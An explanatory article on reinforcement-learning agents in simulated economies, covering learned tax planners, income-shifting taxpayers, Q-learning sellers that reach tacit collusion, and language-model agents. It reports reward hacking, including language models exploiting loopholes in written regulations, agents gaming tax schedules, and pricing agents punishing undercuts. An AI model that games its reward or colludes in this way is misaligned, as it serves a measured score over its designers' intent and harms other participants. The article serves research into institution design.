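# What reinforcement-learning agents in simulated economies teach about designing institutions

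## What does it mean to train agents inside a simulated economy?

A simulated economy is a computer program that models the basic workings of a market, a tax system or a shared resource by specifying what each participant can do and what it earns as a result. Economists have long written rules by hand for how the participants behave. Many researchers now let the participants learn how to behave through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error in which actions followed by high rewards become more likely. In some experiments, another program learns at the same time to set the rules that apply to the participants, such as tax rates.

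The method interests people who design institutions. An institution is a set of rules, with their monitoring and enforcement, that determines what participants may do and the consequences of doing it. People adapt to such rules, sometimes in ways that defeat them. No government can try twenty tax codes on its citizens to find out how they would adapt, but a designer can test that many in a simulation. Agents in simulated economies have kept prices high without any agreement, moved income between years to lower their tax, found loopholes in written rules and exhausted shared resources. Whether such results carry over to people or firms depends a good deal on how the agents learned their behaviour.

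### Two sellers and a price

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses a market small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers offer similar products. Each day they simultaneously choose a whole-number price from 0 to 9, and each unit costs 1 to make. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 10 − 2p + q units, so its profit is (p − 1)(10 − 2p + q). If both charge 4, each earns 18. If both charge 5, each earns 20. If one charges 4 and the other 5, the cheaper seller earns 21 and the more expensive one earns 16.

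An agent is a program that plays one of these sellers. It observes, for example, yesterday's two prices, chooses an action (today's price) and receives a reward (today's profit). Its policy determines how it acts on what it observes, often with some randomness. For example, after a day when both sellers charged 5, it might charge 5 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise. To avoid confusion, a government's policy is better called a rule or a tax schedule. An episode is one run of the market, perhaps a hundred days, after which the simulation resets the market and the agent starts again, keeping what it has learned.

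In training, an agent observes and acts, the environment returns a reward and a new situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy. This loop then repeats. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes it for one agent and then for many. The policy is usually random at the start. When training ends, researchers often switch off the learning and study the frozen policy to see what the agent will do without further practice.

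### Learning with a table

Tabular Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gives the agent a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

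In the pricing example, s is yesterday's pair of prices, a is the price the agent has just charged, r is the profit it earned and s′ is the new pair of prices. The term max Q(s′, ·) is the largest entry in the row for s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much tomorrow's reward counts relative to today's. The bracketed term is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

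*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicates the standard pricing simulation with α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95. At this discount factor, earning 18 a day forever is worth 360 and earning 20 a day forever is worth 400. Suppose both sellers charged 5 yesterday, and today our agent tries 4 while its rival stays at 5, which earns our agent 21. Suppose also that the entry for this move was 370 and that the highest entry in the row for the new situation is 360. The new evidence is 21 + 0.95 × 360 = 363, which is 7 below the old estimate, so the entry changes by 0.15 × (−7) = −1.05, to 368.95.

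Undercutting earned more today than matching would have (21 against 20), but its estimate still fell because it led to a situation with a low estimated value. If the best entry in that row had been 380, the new evidence would have been 382 and the estimate would have risen to 371.8. The table thus gradually comes to reflect the rival's reactions, although nobody programmed a rule about retaliation.

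An entry changes only when the agent tries the corresponding action, so the agent has to experiment. Usually, as in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), the agent picks a random price with a probability that starts at 1 and falls towards zero, and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry. The table fills slowly because even 15 prices and a memory of one day give 225 situations and 3,375 entries. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that an agent cannot learn to collude while its rival still prices at random, because the agent's price today has no effect on the rival's price tomorrow. In Rawat's market, the best price against a rival that picks each price from 0 to 9 with equal probability is 4.

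### Learning with a neural network

Tables don't work when there are too many situations to list. They also keep separate entries for nearly identical situations, so nothing learned about one carries over to the other. A neural network avoids both problems. It is a function that takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each action, using many adjustable numbers called weights.

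Policy-gradient methods adjust those weights directly. The agent plays a batch of episodes, drawing its actions from the network's probabilities. For each action, the method adds up the rewards that followed and compares the sum with a benchmark, such as the average over similar episodes. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make actions that beat the benchmark more likely and those that fell short less likely, and the agent plays another batch. Ronald Williams published the basic version in 1992. A widely used refinement, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much a single update can change the policy.

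For language models, the benchmark often comes from a group of attempts at the same task. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) trains small language models to set prices this way, in groups of eight sessions that share the same random draws. If all eight sessions make the same choice, the model has no difference to learn from, and an action it never tries cannot become more likely, however high its reward would have been.

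### Why several learners are harder than one

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. In the two-seller market, if prices need not be whole numbers, the best response to a rival's price q on any single day is 3 + q/4. If the rival charges 8, the best response is 5. The rival's best response to 5 is 4.25, the best response to that is about 4.06, and the prices approach 4. When both sellers charge 4, each price is a best response to the other. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant gains by changing only its own behaviour. Both sellers would earn more, 20.25 each, if they both charged 5.5, but either could then gain by undercutting the other.

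In a fixed environment with one learner, Q-learning's table has been proven to converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every situation often enough and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof no longer applies when there is a second learner, because the same price in the same situation earns a different profit once the rival's policy has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best response to an opponent that always plays rock, but only until the opponent learns too. Credit is also hard to assign, because a seller whose profit rises cannot easily tell whether its own new price or its rival's caused the increase.

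The problem is worse in larger economies. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy with 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government that taxes them. A firm experimenting with absurd wages changes what workers can earn, and a government experimenting with taxes changes it too. Agents that trained independently often learned only trivial behaviour, so the researchers introduced the different types in stages. Two-level training has the same difficulty by design, because a tax-setting planner learns alongside the taxpayers.

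Training doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, so researchers have to check for one afterward. Curry and colleagues let one type of agent keep training while the rest stay fixed, and measure how much it gains. A small gain suggests an approximate equilibrium, though the search may have missed a better policy. For a table of 225 situations, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, which removes that doubt.

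In the small market, independent learning works well. Rawat ran two Q-learners for 50,000 rounds in each of 20 runs, and they settled on a price of 4, with a profit of 18. Those agents had no memory of past prices, so they could not base their price on what the rival charged in the previous round. Sellers that remember past prices may settle on a different price and profit.

### Designing rules for self-interested participants

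Mechanism design is the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested behaviour produces a desired outcome. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Leonid Hurwicz, Eric S. Maskin and Roger B. Myerson* (2007) applies it to free and regulated markets and to dealings inside firms. Hurwicz, who started the field, treated an institution as a system in which participants send messages, such as bids, and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Economists can then compare the outcomes they predict for a market with those they predict for a vast range of alternatives (Nobel Prize, 2018).

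In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by honestly reporting what only they know. A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid has this property, because your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay, so you can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to you. If winners pay their own bids, you do better by bidding less. A later result, the revelation principle, simplifies the designer's search by showing that any outcome a mechanism can reach in equilibrium can also be reached by one in which honest reporting is optimal.

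The theory gives exact answers only for models simple enough to solve. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) treats income tax as a mechanism design problem and uses reinforcement learning because economies with many periods, trade and unequal skills are too complex to solve algebraically. Historical data alone are not enough, because they record how people behaved under the old rules, and people may behave differently under new ones (the Lucas critique).

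Another problem for designers is that they can reward only what they can measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people have something to gain by changing it. Machine-learning researchers call the same failure reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the reward function, the formula that computes its reward, without doing what the formula's author wanted. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that regulations and reward functions share a structure, since both set measurable criteria, with thresholds and exceptions, that only partly capture the intent behind them.

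Suppose a regulator wants goods to be cheap and fines any seller whose price is above 4 on the last day of the month. The simulation subtracts the fine from that day's profit, so the rule becomes part of the seller's reward function. A seller that observes the date can learn to charge 4 on that day and more on the others, which complies with the rule but makes goods no cheaper for the rest of the month.

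I think the comparison has limits. A reward function assigns a number to every case, whereas a judge or an inspector can interpret a regulation according to its purpose. An experimenter also knows a simulated agent's objective exactly, because the experimenter specified it, while economists must estimate the preferences of real taxpayers and firms.

### Three kinds of study

News stories about "AI agents" that collude or cheat in a simulated market may be based on any of three experimental designs, which support different conclusions.

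Agents trained from scratch begin with an uninformed table or a network of random weights. Their behavior comes from the simulation's rules and rewards, and from quirks of the learning method. This makes them well suited to showing what a set of incentives can produce in participants with no prior concept of a cartel or a tax dodge. They also need a great deal of practice. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair of sellers for two million rounds, which would take nearly 5,500 years at one price a day.

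Other researchers put a finished language model in the market without further training, so it responds only to its prompt, the market history and any notes it has kept. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) separates such agents from "standard learners", whose policies change with market feedback. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) reran classic economic experiments with language models in place of people, using a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. The markets approached equilibrium more slowly than human ones or did not reach it. These results are good evidence of how particular models behave under particular prompts, but poor evidence of what agents would learn from the market's incentives, because the models learned their behaviour before entering the market.

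In the remaining design, researchers train a language model on the simulation's own rewards. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate achieved a seller's surplus ratio of 0.425, compared with 0.379 for Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Such a study can show what training on a reward adds to an already capable model, provided the researchers also test the model before training. It is weaker evidence that a strategy is unprofitable or out of reach, because the model may hardly ever have tried it.

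Tran and Yu compared three kinds of agents in one pricing game. Q-learners trained from scratch answered a rival's price cut with a deeper cut. Qwen3-0.6B, a language model that hadn't been trained on the game, charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. After training against copies of itself, the same model priced close to the Nash equilibrium but still ignored its rival.

### The simulated settings

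Taxation has had the most attention from builders of simulations. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EconGym*, compare their own platform, which offers more than 25 tasks including pensions and monetary policy, with seven earlier ones, and four of the seven handle only tax. The main experiments on institutions fall into four groups:

- Taxation: in the economy of Zheng and colleagues, four or ten agents of unequal skill gather materials, trade and build houses. Their reward rises with income after tax and falls with labour, and an episode covers ten tax years of 100 steps each.
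- Pricing: two or more sellers set prices over and over, with profit as the reward. The rules in question are those of the marketplace and of competition law.
- Shared resources: agents harvest from a stock that regrows, such as a fishery. Each gains by taking more now, and all lose if the stock collapses.
- Written regulations: Liu and colleagues built 72 environments out of text, 32 of them from real regulations whose loopholes legislators or regulators later closed. A language model proposes a strategy in plain words, and a second model works out the consequences and scores them.

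## What happens when a tax authority learns alongside the taxpayers?

The best-known experiment on taxation is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce and their colleagues published in versions from 2020 to 2022. In it, a planner learns to set income tax while the taxpayers learn to work, trade and pay less tax. The training has two levels because the planner has to account for how taxpayers respond to the taxes it sets. In the simulation, the planner's taxes did better than a standard formula from economic theory, even though high earners learned to lower their bills by moving income from one year to another.

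### Wood, stone and houses

Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a square grid, 25 cells wide for four agents and 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and agents collect them by stepping there. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, earning between 10 and 30 coins depending on the agent's skill. Agents can also sell wood and stone to one another for up to 10 coins a unit. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take labour, and each action takes the same amount for every agent.

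The agents learn to divide the work without being assigned jobs. In the 2020 version, building a house earned the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. If the least skilled agent instead sells a unit of wood and a unit of stone to the most skilled for 8 coins each, it earns 16 coins, and the buyer still makes about 6 on the house. So the less skilled agents became gatherers and the most skilled became a builder.

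At the start of each tax year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, choosing from multiples of 5% between 0 and 100%. The marginal rate is the share taken from each additional coin an agent earns within a bracket. The brackets match the US federal ones for 2018, with one coin representing $1,000, so the top bracket starts at about 510 coins. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents.

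The planner observes coins, materials, market prices and past incomes, but not skill or labour. A skilled builder who works little can therefore look the same as a less skilled one who works hard. Since the planner cannot tax skill, it has to tax income, which discourages work.

### One optimisation inside another

An agent's utility depends on the coins it holds, C, and the labour it has done so far, L:

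u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

The constant η is greater than zero and makes each extra coin add less utility than the one before. If η were 0.5, going from 100 coins to 200 would add about 8.3 to utility, while going from 400 to 500 would add about 4.7. The agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility.

The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues define in two ways. The first multiplies equality by productivity, which is the sum of all incomes. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents and G is the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Equality is 0 when one agent owns everything and 1 when all agents own the same amount. The second definition, which they call utilitarian, is an average of the agents' utilities weighted in inverse proportion to income, so the utility of an agent with 100 coins counts four times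 as much as that of an agent with 400.

The whole problem then looks like this:

choose P to maximise W(P, π\*(P)),

where, for every agent i, π\*ᵢ(P) maximises Uᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ(P), P)

P is the planner's rule for setting tax rates, and W is expected welfare over an episode. Uᵢ is agent i's expected utility, with later gains discounted. πᵢ is agent i's policy, and π\*₋ᵢ is the set of policies of all the other agents. In the second line, every agent plays a best response to the taxes and the other agents.

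A planner that didn't account for how taxpayers change their behaviour would tax far too much. If behaviour never changed, taking all income and sharing it out equally would bring perfect equality without reducing output. When Zheng and colleagues tried full redistribution in the 2020 version, they got nearly perfect equality but very low output.

### Keeping the training from collapsing

Zheng and colleagues update the agents and the planner together, rather than running a new round of training for each tax schedule. Both sides therefore face the moving-target problem. New tax rates change what agents earn from their work, and new behaviour changes the welfare that the same rates produce.

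Untrained agents make this worse. Most random actions take labour and few earn anything, so an agent can easily learn to do nothing. A high tax early in training makes doing nothing even more attractive, because it takes much of the income from the few actions that earn any. Once the agents stop working, there is no income to tax, so the planner cannot learn which rates are better.

The researchers' remedy was to bring in the difficulties gradually:

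1. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes. Labour starts out cheap and rises to its full cost while the agents learn to earn a living.
2. Taxes then begin under a cap on the marginal rate. In the 2020 version the cap rose from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million steps of this phase.
3. At first the planner sets rates largely at random. Its training objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, and the researchers slowly shrink the bonus so that the planner starts to care more about welfare.

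Agents can see the current tax schedule before they act, so by training on thousands of random schedules they learn roughly how to respond to each kind. In the notation above, they have approximated π\*(P) for many values of P before the planner begins to choose among them. When the researchers reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve welfare.

Training was unstable even with these measures. The planner's reward fell as taxes were introduced, started to rise at about 30 million steps and swung widely before it settled. Zheng and colleagues continued this phase for a billion steps. Repeated runs of the same economy ended with similar tax schedules, while different economies produced clearly different ones. The schedules are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single run, though this does not prove that the agents had reached an equilibrium.

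### Does the planner beat the textbook formula?

The economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula in 2001 for the best marginal tax rate at an income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) e(z))

Here G(z) is the value society places on an extra coin for people who earn more than z, relative to its value for the average person. It is not the Gini index. The term a(z) is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share of it that they keep rises by 1%. The more strongly people respond to taxes, the lower the rate should be. For example, if G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, the tax rate is 31% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 12% with an elasticity of 3.

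Saez's formula applies to an economy in which the government sets taxes once and everyone then decides once how much to work. Zheng and colleagues built such an economy with 100 agents to test their method against a known answer. The planner learned a tax schedule very close to Saez's, and the difference in welfare between the two was not statistically significant.

In Gather-Trade-Build, where no exact answer is available, the planner's taxes did better than those set by Saez's formula. With four agents, utilitarian welfare was about 8% higher and equality times productivity was about 12% higher. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%.

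These gains depend on how the researchers chose the elasticity for the formula. In the 2020 version they estimated it by regression, as economists do with real data, and reported a 16% gain in equality times productivity. In 2022 they tried many elasticities in the simulation and used the best one for each objective. In the four-agent economy, regression gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3. No finance ministry could tune the formula this way, so the 2022 comparison favours the Saez formula. But the formula was never meant to maximise equality times productivity, so the utilitarian comparison is fairer. The gain on that measure with ten agents was only 2%.

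Unlike the comparison schedules, the planner's schedule in the four-agent economy put its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates just below and just above that range. It also transferred 46% more wealth from the most skilled agent to the rest than the comparison schedules did.

Trade helps explain why the formula fell short. Zheng and colleagues looked at the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins, which only the most skilled agent earned. When that rate rose, the two least skilled agents' incomes fell, although they never paid it. The top earner bought less wood and stone, both the price and the amount traded fell, and the gatherers earned less. Saez's formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that each person responds to taxes independently.

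The 2020 version shows the same effect from the builder's side. Under Saez's taxes, the most skilled agent spent more time collecting its own materials, which the others could have done, and total income from building fell. With only four agents, one builder accounts for much of the demand, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect. But a tax on a buyer can hurt its suppliers in larger economies too.

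### Moving income between years

Tax gaming means lawfully shifting income between periods to pay less tax. Zheng and colleagues found that high earners learned to do this by alternating between years of high and low income, which made their total tax bill lower than if they had earned the same amount evenly. Nobody programmed this strategy into the agents, who learned it by trial and error. They could see the current tax rates, how much of the year had passed and the rate on their next coin.

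An agent can lower its total tax by earning its income in one year instead of spreading it over two, if the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax takes 40% of the first 100 coins an agent earns in a year and 10% of anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 40 each year, or 80 in total. An agent that earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays only 50, because 100 of its coins are taxed at 10%.

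Reversing the rates also reverses the incentive, because the agent with even earnings then pays 10 twice, or 20 in total, while the other pays 10 plus 40, or 50.

| Income in the two years | Tax if rates fall (40%, then 10%) | Tax if rates rise (10%, then 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 and 150 | 65 | 35 |
| 0 and 200 | 50 | 50 |

To put this generally, let T(z) be the tax on a year's income z. Compare earning m in both years with earning m − d in one and m + d in the other. Uneven earning costs less when

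T(m + d) − T(m) < T(m) − T(m − d)

The left side is the extra tax in the good year, and the right side is the tax saved in the bad year. If marginal rates fall with income, taxpayers therefore pay less by earning unevenly, as long as the shift is large enough to reach a lower-rate bracket. If rates rise with income, they pay less by earning evenly. Under a flat rate, the timing of income doesn't change the total tax.

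This condition fits what happened in the simulation. Saez's formula produced rates that mostly fell with income, because the simulated economy had few very high incomes. The planner's rates dropped sharply at an income of 160 coins. Agents gamed both schedules but not the US one, whose rates climb from 10% to 37%. Under the planner's schedule, incomes in the 204–510 bracket were at least 64% more common than under the other schedules, as one would expect if high earners concentrate their income in years when they can use the low rates.

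Gaming the tax schedule takes money from the other agents. In a four-agent economy where revenue is split equally, an agent that cuts its tax by 30 coins also cuts everyone's share by 7.5, so it gains 22.5 and the other three lose 7.5 each. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but its schedule still raised more revenue and achieved higher welfare than any of the others. The planner was trained to maximize welfare, and the best schedule it found left some room for gaming.

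The lesson for a designer is to avoid marginal rates that fall with income, but it applies mainly to people who control the timing of their income, such as business owners. Income is unusually easy to move between years in this simulation. An agent can keep its wood and stone and build next year. Its utility depends on the coins it has accumulated, so a year without income does it no harm beyond the delay. Outside the simulation, most families have to spend money every year, and most employees cannot choose when their employer pays them.

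Tax rates that rise with income also take more from people whose income is irregular through no choice of their own. In the example, a person who earns 0 and then 200 pays 50, while a neighbour who earns the same total in equal amounts pays 20. A tax on average income over several years would treat the two alike and remove the reward for gaming, but the planner could only set rates for one year at a time.

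The condition also assumes that the schedule stays the same. If people expect lower rates next year, even a flat tax gives them a reason to postpone income. The US schedule in the simulation was fixed, whereas Saez's and the planner's could change, so its rising rates may not be the only reason the agents did not game it.

Finally, the agents could not hide income, because the simulation calculates it directly from the change in each agent's coins. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would respond to a tax they can evade.

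### Adding firms and more households

Curry and colleagues simulate an economy with firms, which Gather-Trade-Build lacks. The firms choose their own prices and wages, and workers choose where to work and what to buy. Firms can set prices too high or too low, and the simulation rations goods that run short. Most models of this kind instead assume that prices adjust until supply equals demand.

Once the firms began to learn, they quickly raised prices and lowered wages, and the workers' utility fell. The government's response depended on how it defined welfare. Curry and colleagues used one definition that counted only consumers and another that also counted profits. Under the second, the firms did even better after the government started learning. When firms could also export, training reached several quite different approximate equilibria, so a designer who ran the model once would see only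 one of them.

Rawat surveys some larger models. In 2026, Gabriele and colleagues trained 529 simulated households and reproduced the wealth distribution of a standard macroeconomic model, a useful check on the method. In a 2025 tax game by Mi and colleagues, a government learned alongside 1,000 households. Its taxes raised output per person fourfold compared with Saez's formula and nineteenfold compared with the 2022 US tax schedule.

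Gains that large are a reason to doubt the simulated economy, because no change in income tax could plausibly multiply a real country's output by nineteen. The AI Economist's planner beat the same formula by 2% to 12%, so the size of the advantage depends a lot on the model.

### Several governments at once

In these models, a government's tax base cannot leave. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates several economies whose governments compete for capital. Each government taxes income, wealth and capital and decides how much to spend, while the households in its economy decide how much to work and save. Each government's reward combines output and equality.

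Capital moves according to a simple rule:

change in capital = −φ × (own capital tax rate − average rate) × own capital

The constant φ sets how mobile capital is. If φ is 1, a government that charges 30% when the average is 20% loses a tenth of its capital that year. During training, φ starts near zero and rises slowly, so each government can learn to manage its own economy before it has to compete. Governments also keep their taxes fixed for ten years at a time, which gives households time to respond before the rates change again.

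With two economies, this method produced 5.0% less income inequality and 4.1% more output than ordinary independent training, though households consumed 4.8% less. With five, it produced the lowest inequality and the highest consumption of the four training methods compared, but also the lowest output. These results compare ways of training the agents, so they do not show that the learned taxes would improve on an existing tax system.

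In the simulation, the governments' capital-tax settings generally rose as the researchers added economies, and fell only in the largest test, with 50. This differs from the race to the bottom that economists often predict, in which governments keep cutting taxes to attract capital from one another.

One possible reason is that only differences in tax rates move capital, so governments that all raise their rates together lose none of it. But each could still attract capital by undercutting the rest. Guo and colleagues measured output, consumption, inequality and how long the economies survived, but not whether any single government would have gained by cutting its rate. The governments may have learned to keep rates up, or they may not have learned to compete.

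### Language models as taxpayers and planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an already trained language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the workers and the planner, without changing its weights. Instead, each prompt contains a record of what the model tried before and how well it worked. The researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

The simulation has 100 workers, with skills that match US census data. Each worker has a written persona. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. At each step, every worker chooses how many hours to work per week, from 0 to 100. Once a tax year, the planner can raise or lower each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points.

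As in the AI Economist, the planner had to give workers time to adjust to new taxes, which took them about 120 steps. With tax years of 128 steps, the planner reached 90% of the best welfare the researchers could find, compared with 62% with tax years of 8 steps. Removing the prompt's instruction to return to schedules that had worked lowered the score from 85% to 63%.

With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the actual US rates for 2024, while a version of Saez's approach produced 114% more. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that their planner improves on Saez's solutions, but in their main results it finished 10–35% below the Saez optimum. They found that optimum by starting from the planner's schedule and improving it, so the planner contributed to that result. Still, the experiment doesn't show that a language model sets better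 taxes than the formula.

The 93% figure also needs careful interpretation, because in this version of the simulation a worker's utility includes a penalty if the language model judges that its character would be dissatisfied with the tax system. The researchers set the penalty so that a tax rate one bracket out of line cuts utility in half. The planner can therefore raise welfare a good deal by setting taxes that suit the opinions the researchers wrote into the prompts, even if nobody earns more.

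Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect their planner. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third got about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who had won. These outcomes could not arise in the AI Economist, because its designers fixed the planner's objective.

### Better by which measure?

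One objection to all of these models is that which tax system comes out best depends on how the researchers define welfare. In the AI Economist, Saez's taxes always beat the US schedule on the utilitarian measure, but the US schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

Equality times productivity also doesn't account for effort. If everyone worked twice as long for 10% more coins, the score would rise by 10%, though everyone might be worse off.

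Zheng and colleagues can reply that their planner works with any objective and had the highest average score on both objectives they used. In one of the six layouts, its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant. I think this is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't settle which taxes to choose. With ten agents, the two objectives led to different tax schedules. Somebody has to make a political decision about how much equality is worth before anyone can use the simulation to recommend a schedule.

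The results depend just as much on what the simulation allows people to do. Zheng and colleagues claim that their approach avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to every new tax. But the agents can adapt only through the actions that the researchers gave them. In Gather-Trade-Build they can shift income between years, but they cannot emigrate or hide what they earn, so a planner trained on them cannot learn to account for either.

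Leaving an action out of a simulation can also hide who pays for a tax. In Gather-Trade-Build, a higher tax on the richest workers reduced what poorer workers earned by selling to them. This cannot happen in the LLM Economist, because its workers do not trade with one another.

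## Do learning agents raise prices without being told to?

Sellers in a simulated market adapt mainly to one another, whereas agents in the tax simulations adapted to rules that a government set. Rawat's two Q-learners, which had no memory of past prices, settled on the competitive price. Sellers that remember the previous period's prices usually settle well above it, although their only instruction is to maximise their own profit. The best-known evidence is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), whose simulated market has since become the standard one.

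### The standard market

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products and set their prices simultaneously in each period. Each buyer takes one of the two products or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 follows what economists call a logit formula:

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Each exponential measures how attractive one option is. The constant a is the quality of a product (2 for both sellers), and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing (0). The constant μ (0.25) reflects how different the products seem to buyers. If μ were close to zero, a tiny price cut would win almost every customer. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

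*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives two benchmarks for this market. The Nash price, the equilibrium price in a single round, is about 1.473 and earns each seller 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.925 and earns each seller 0.3375, or 51% more.

The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They don't know the demand formula and cannot communicate. Each uses tabular Q-learning and sees only the two prices from the previous period. In period t, a seller picks a random price with probability e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues set β to 0.000004 in their main experiment, so a seller chose at random about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. They ended a run once each seller's preferred price for all 225 possible pairs of previous prices had stayed the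 same for 100,000 periods, and they repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

### How high the prices go

The collusion index places the average price on a scale from the Nash price (0) to the monopoly price (1):

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

For an average price of 1.775, this is (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452, or about 0.67.

Calvano and colleagues use the same scale for profit instead of price. Their sellers captured 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. In 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replicated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found a mean collusion index of 0.668.

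The two results differ less than they appear to. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322, which is 87% of the way from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit, because the first increases above the Nash price add far more profit than the last ones before the monopoly price. Measures based on price and profit can also move in opposite directions. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a study of language-model sellers, Lee (2026) notes that profit falls when prices rise far past the monopoly level and buyers leave, while an index based on price keeps rising.

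The averages also combine runs that ended differently. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the original runs. In another 37%, their prices were constant but different from each other, and in the rest they cycled through two or more prices.

High prices could mean that the sellers had learned badly. To check this, Calvano and colleagues changed the market so that collusion could not be profitable. Sellers without memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, earned only slightly more than the Nash profit. Sellers that gave little weight to future profits also priced more competitively. When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the share of the extra profit they captured dropped from 85% to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 of those remaining 16 points. The share rose a little at still lower discount factors, which theory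 doesn't predict. Even so, poor learning alone would not explain why prices fell so far where economic theory predicts they should.

### The forced undercut

Economists call high prices collusion only when each seller maintains them because it would lose by cutting them. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers' policies had settled, then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period given its rival's last price. Both sellers then went back to following their learned policies.

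Suppose both sellers charge about 1.78 and each earn 0.322 per period. A seller that undercuts the other profits most by charging about 1.60. It then earns 0.353 for one period, while its rival earns 0.227. In the experiment, the rival then cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and the undercutter charged slightly more than that. When both charge 1.54, each earns about 0.25. One period at that price costs the undercutter 0.072, more than twice the 0.031 it gained by undercutting.

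Prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92%.

Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as reward and punishment. Sellers that keep their prices up earn high profits, and a seller that undercuts sets off a short price war. They gave two further reasons for this reading, though later experiments have raised doubts about it. After a small undercut, both sellers cut their prices below the undercut price, which would be odd if prices were only drifting back to a resting point. Across learning settings, sellers that responded more harshly to an undercut tended to earn more, with a correlation of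 0.76.

No pair learned to retaliate forever, which is what sellers do in many textbook models of collusion. This is because each seller often tries random prices during training, so one would soon have undercut the other by accident and started a price war that neither could easily leave.

### Why the interpretation matters to competition policy

Competition law mostly targets agreements, and an earlier version of *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) explains why. People who collude first communicate, then change how they set prices, and then prices rise. Authorities look for the communication because they cannot observe a manager's thinking and because high prices can have innocent causes.

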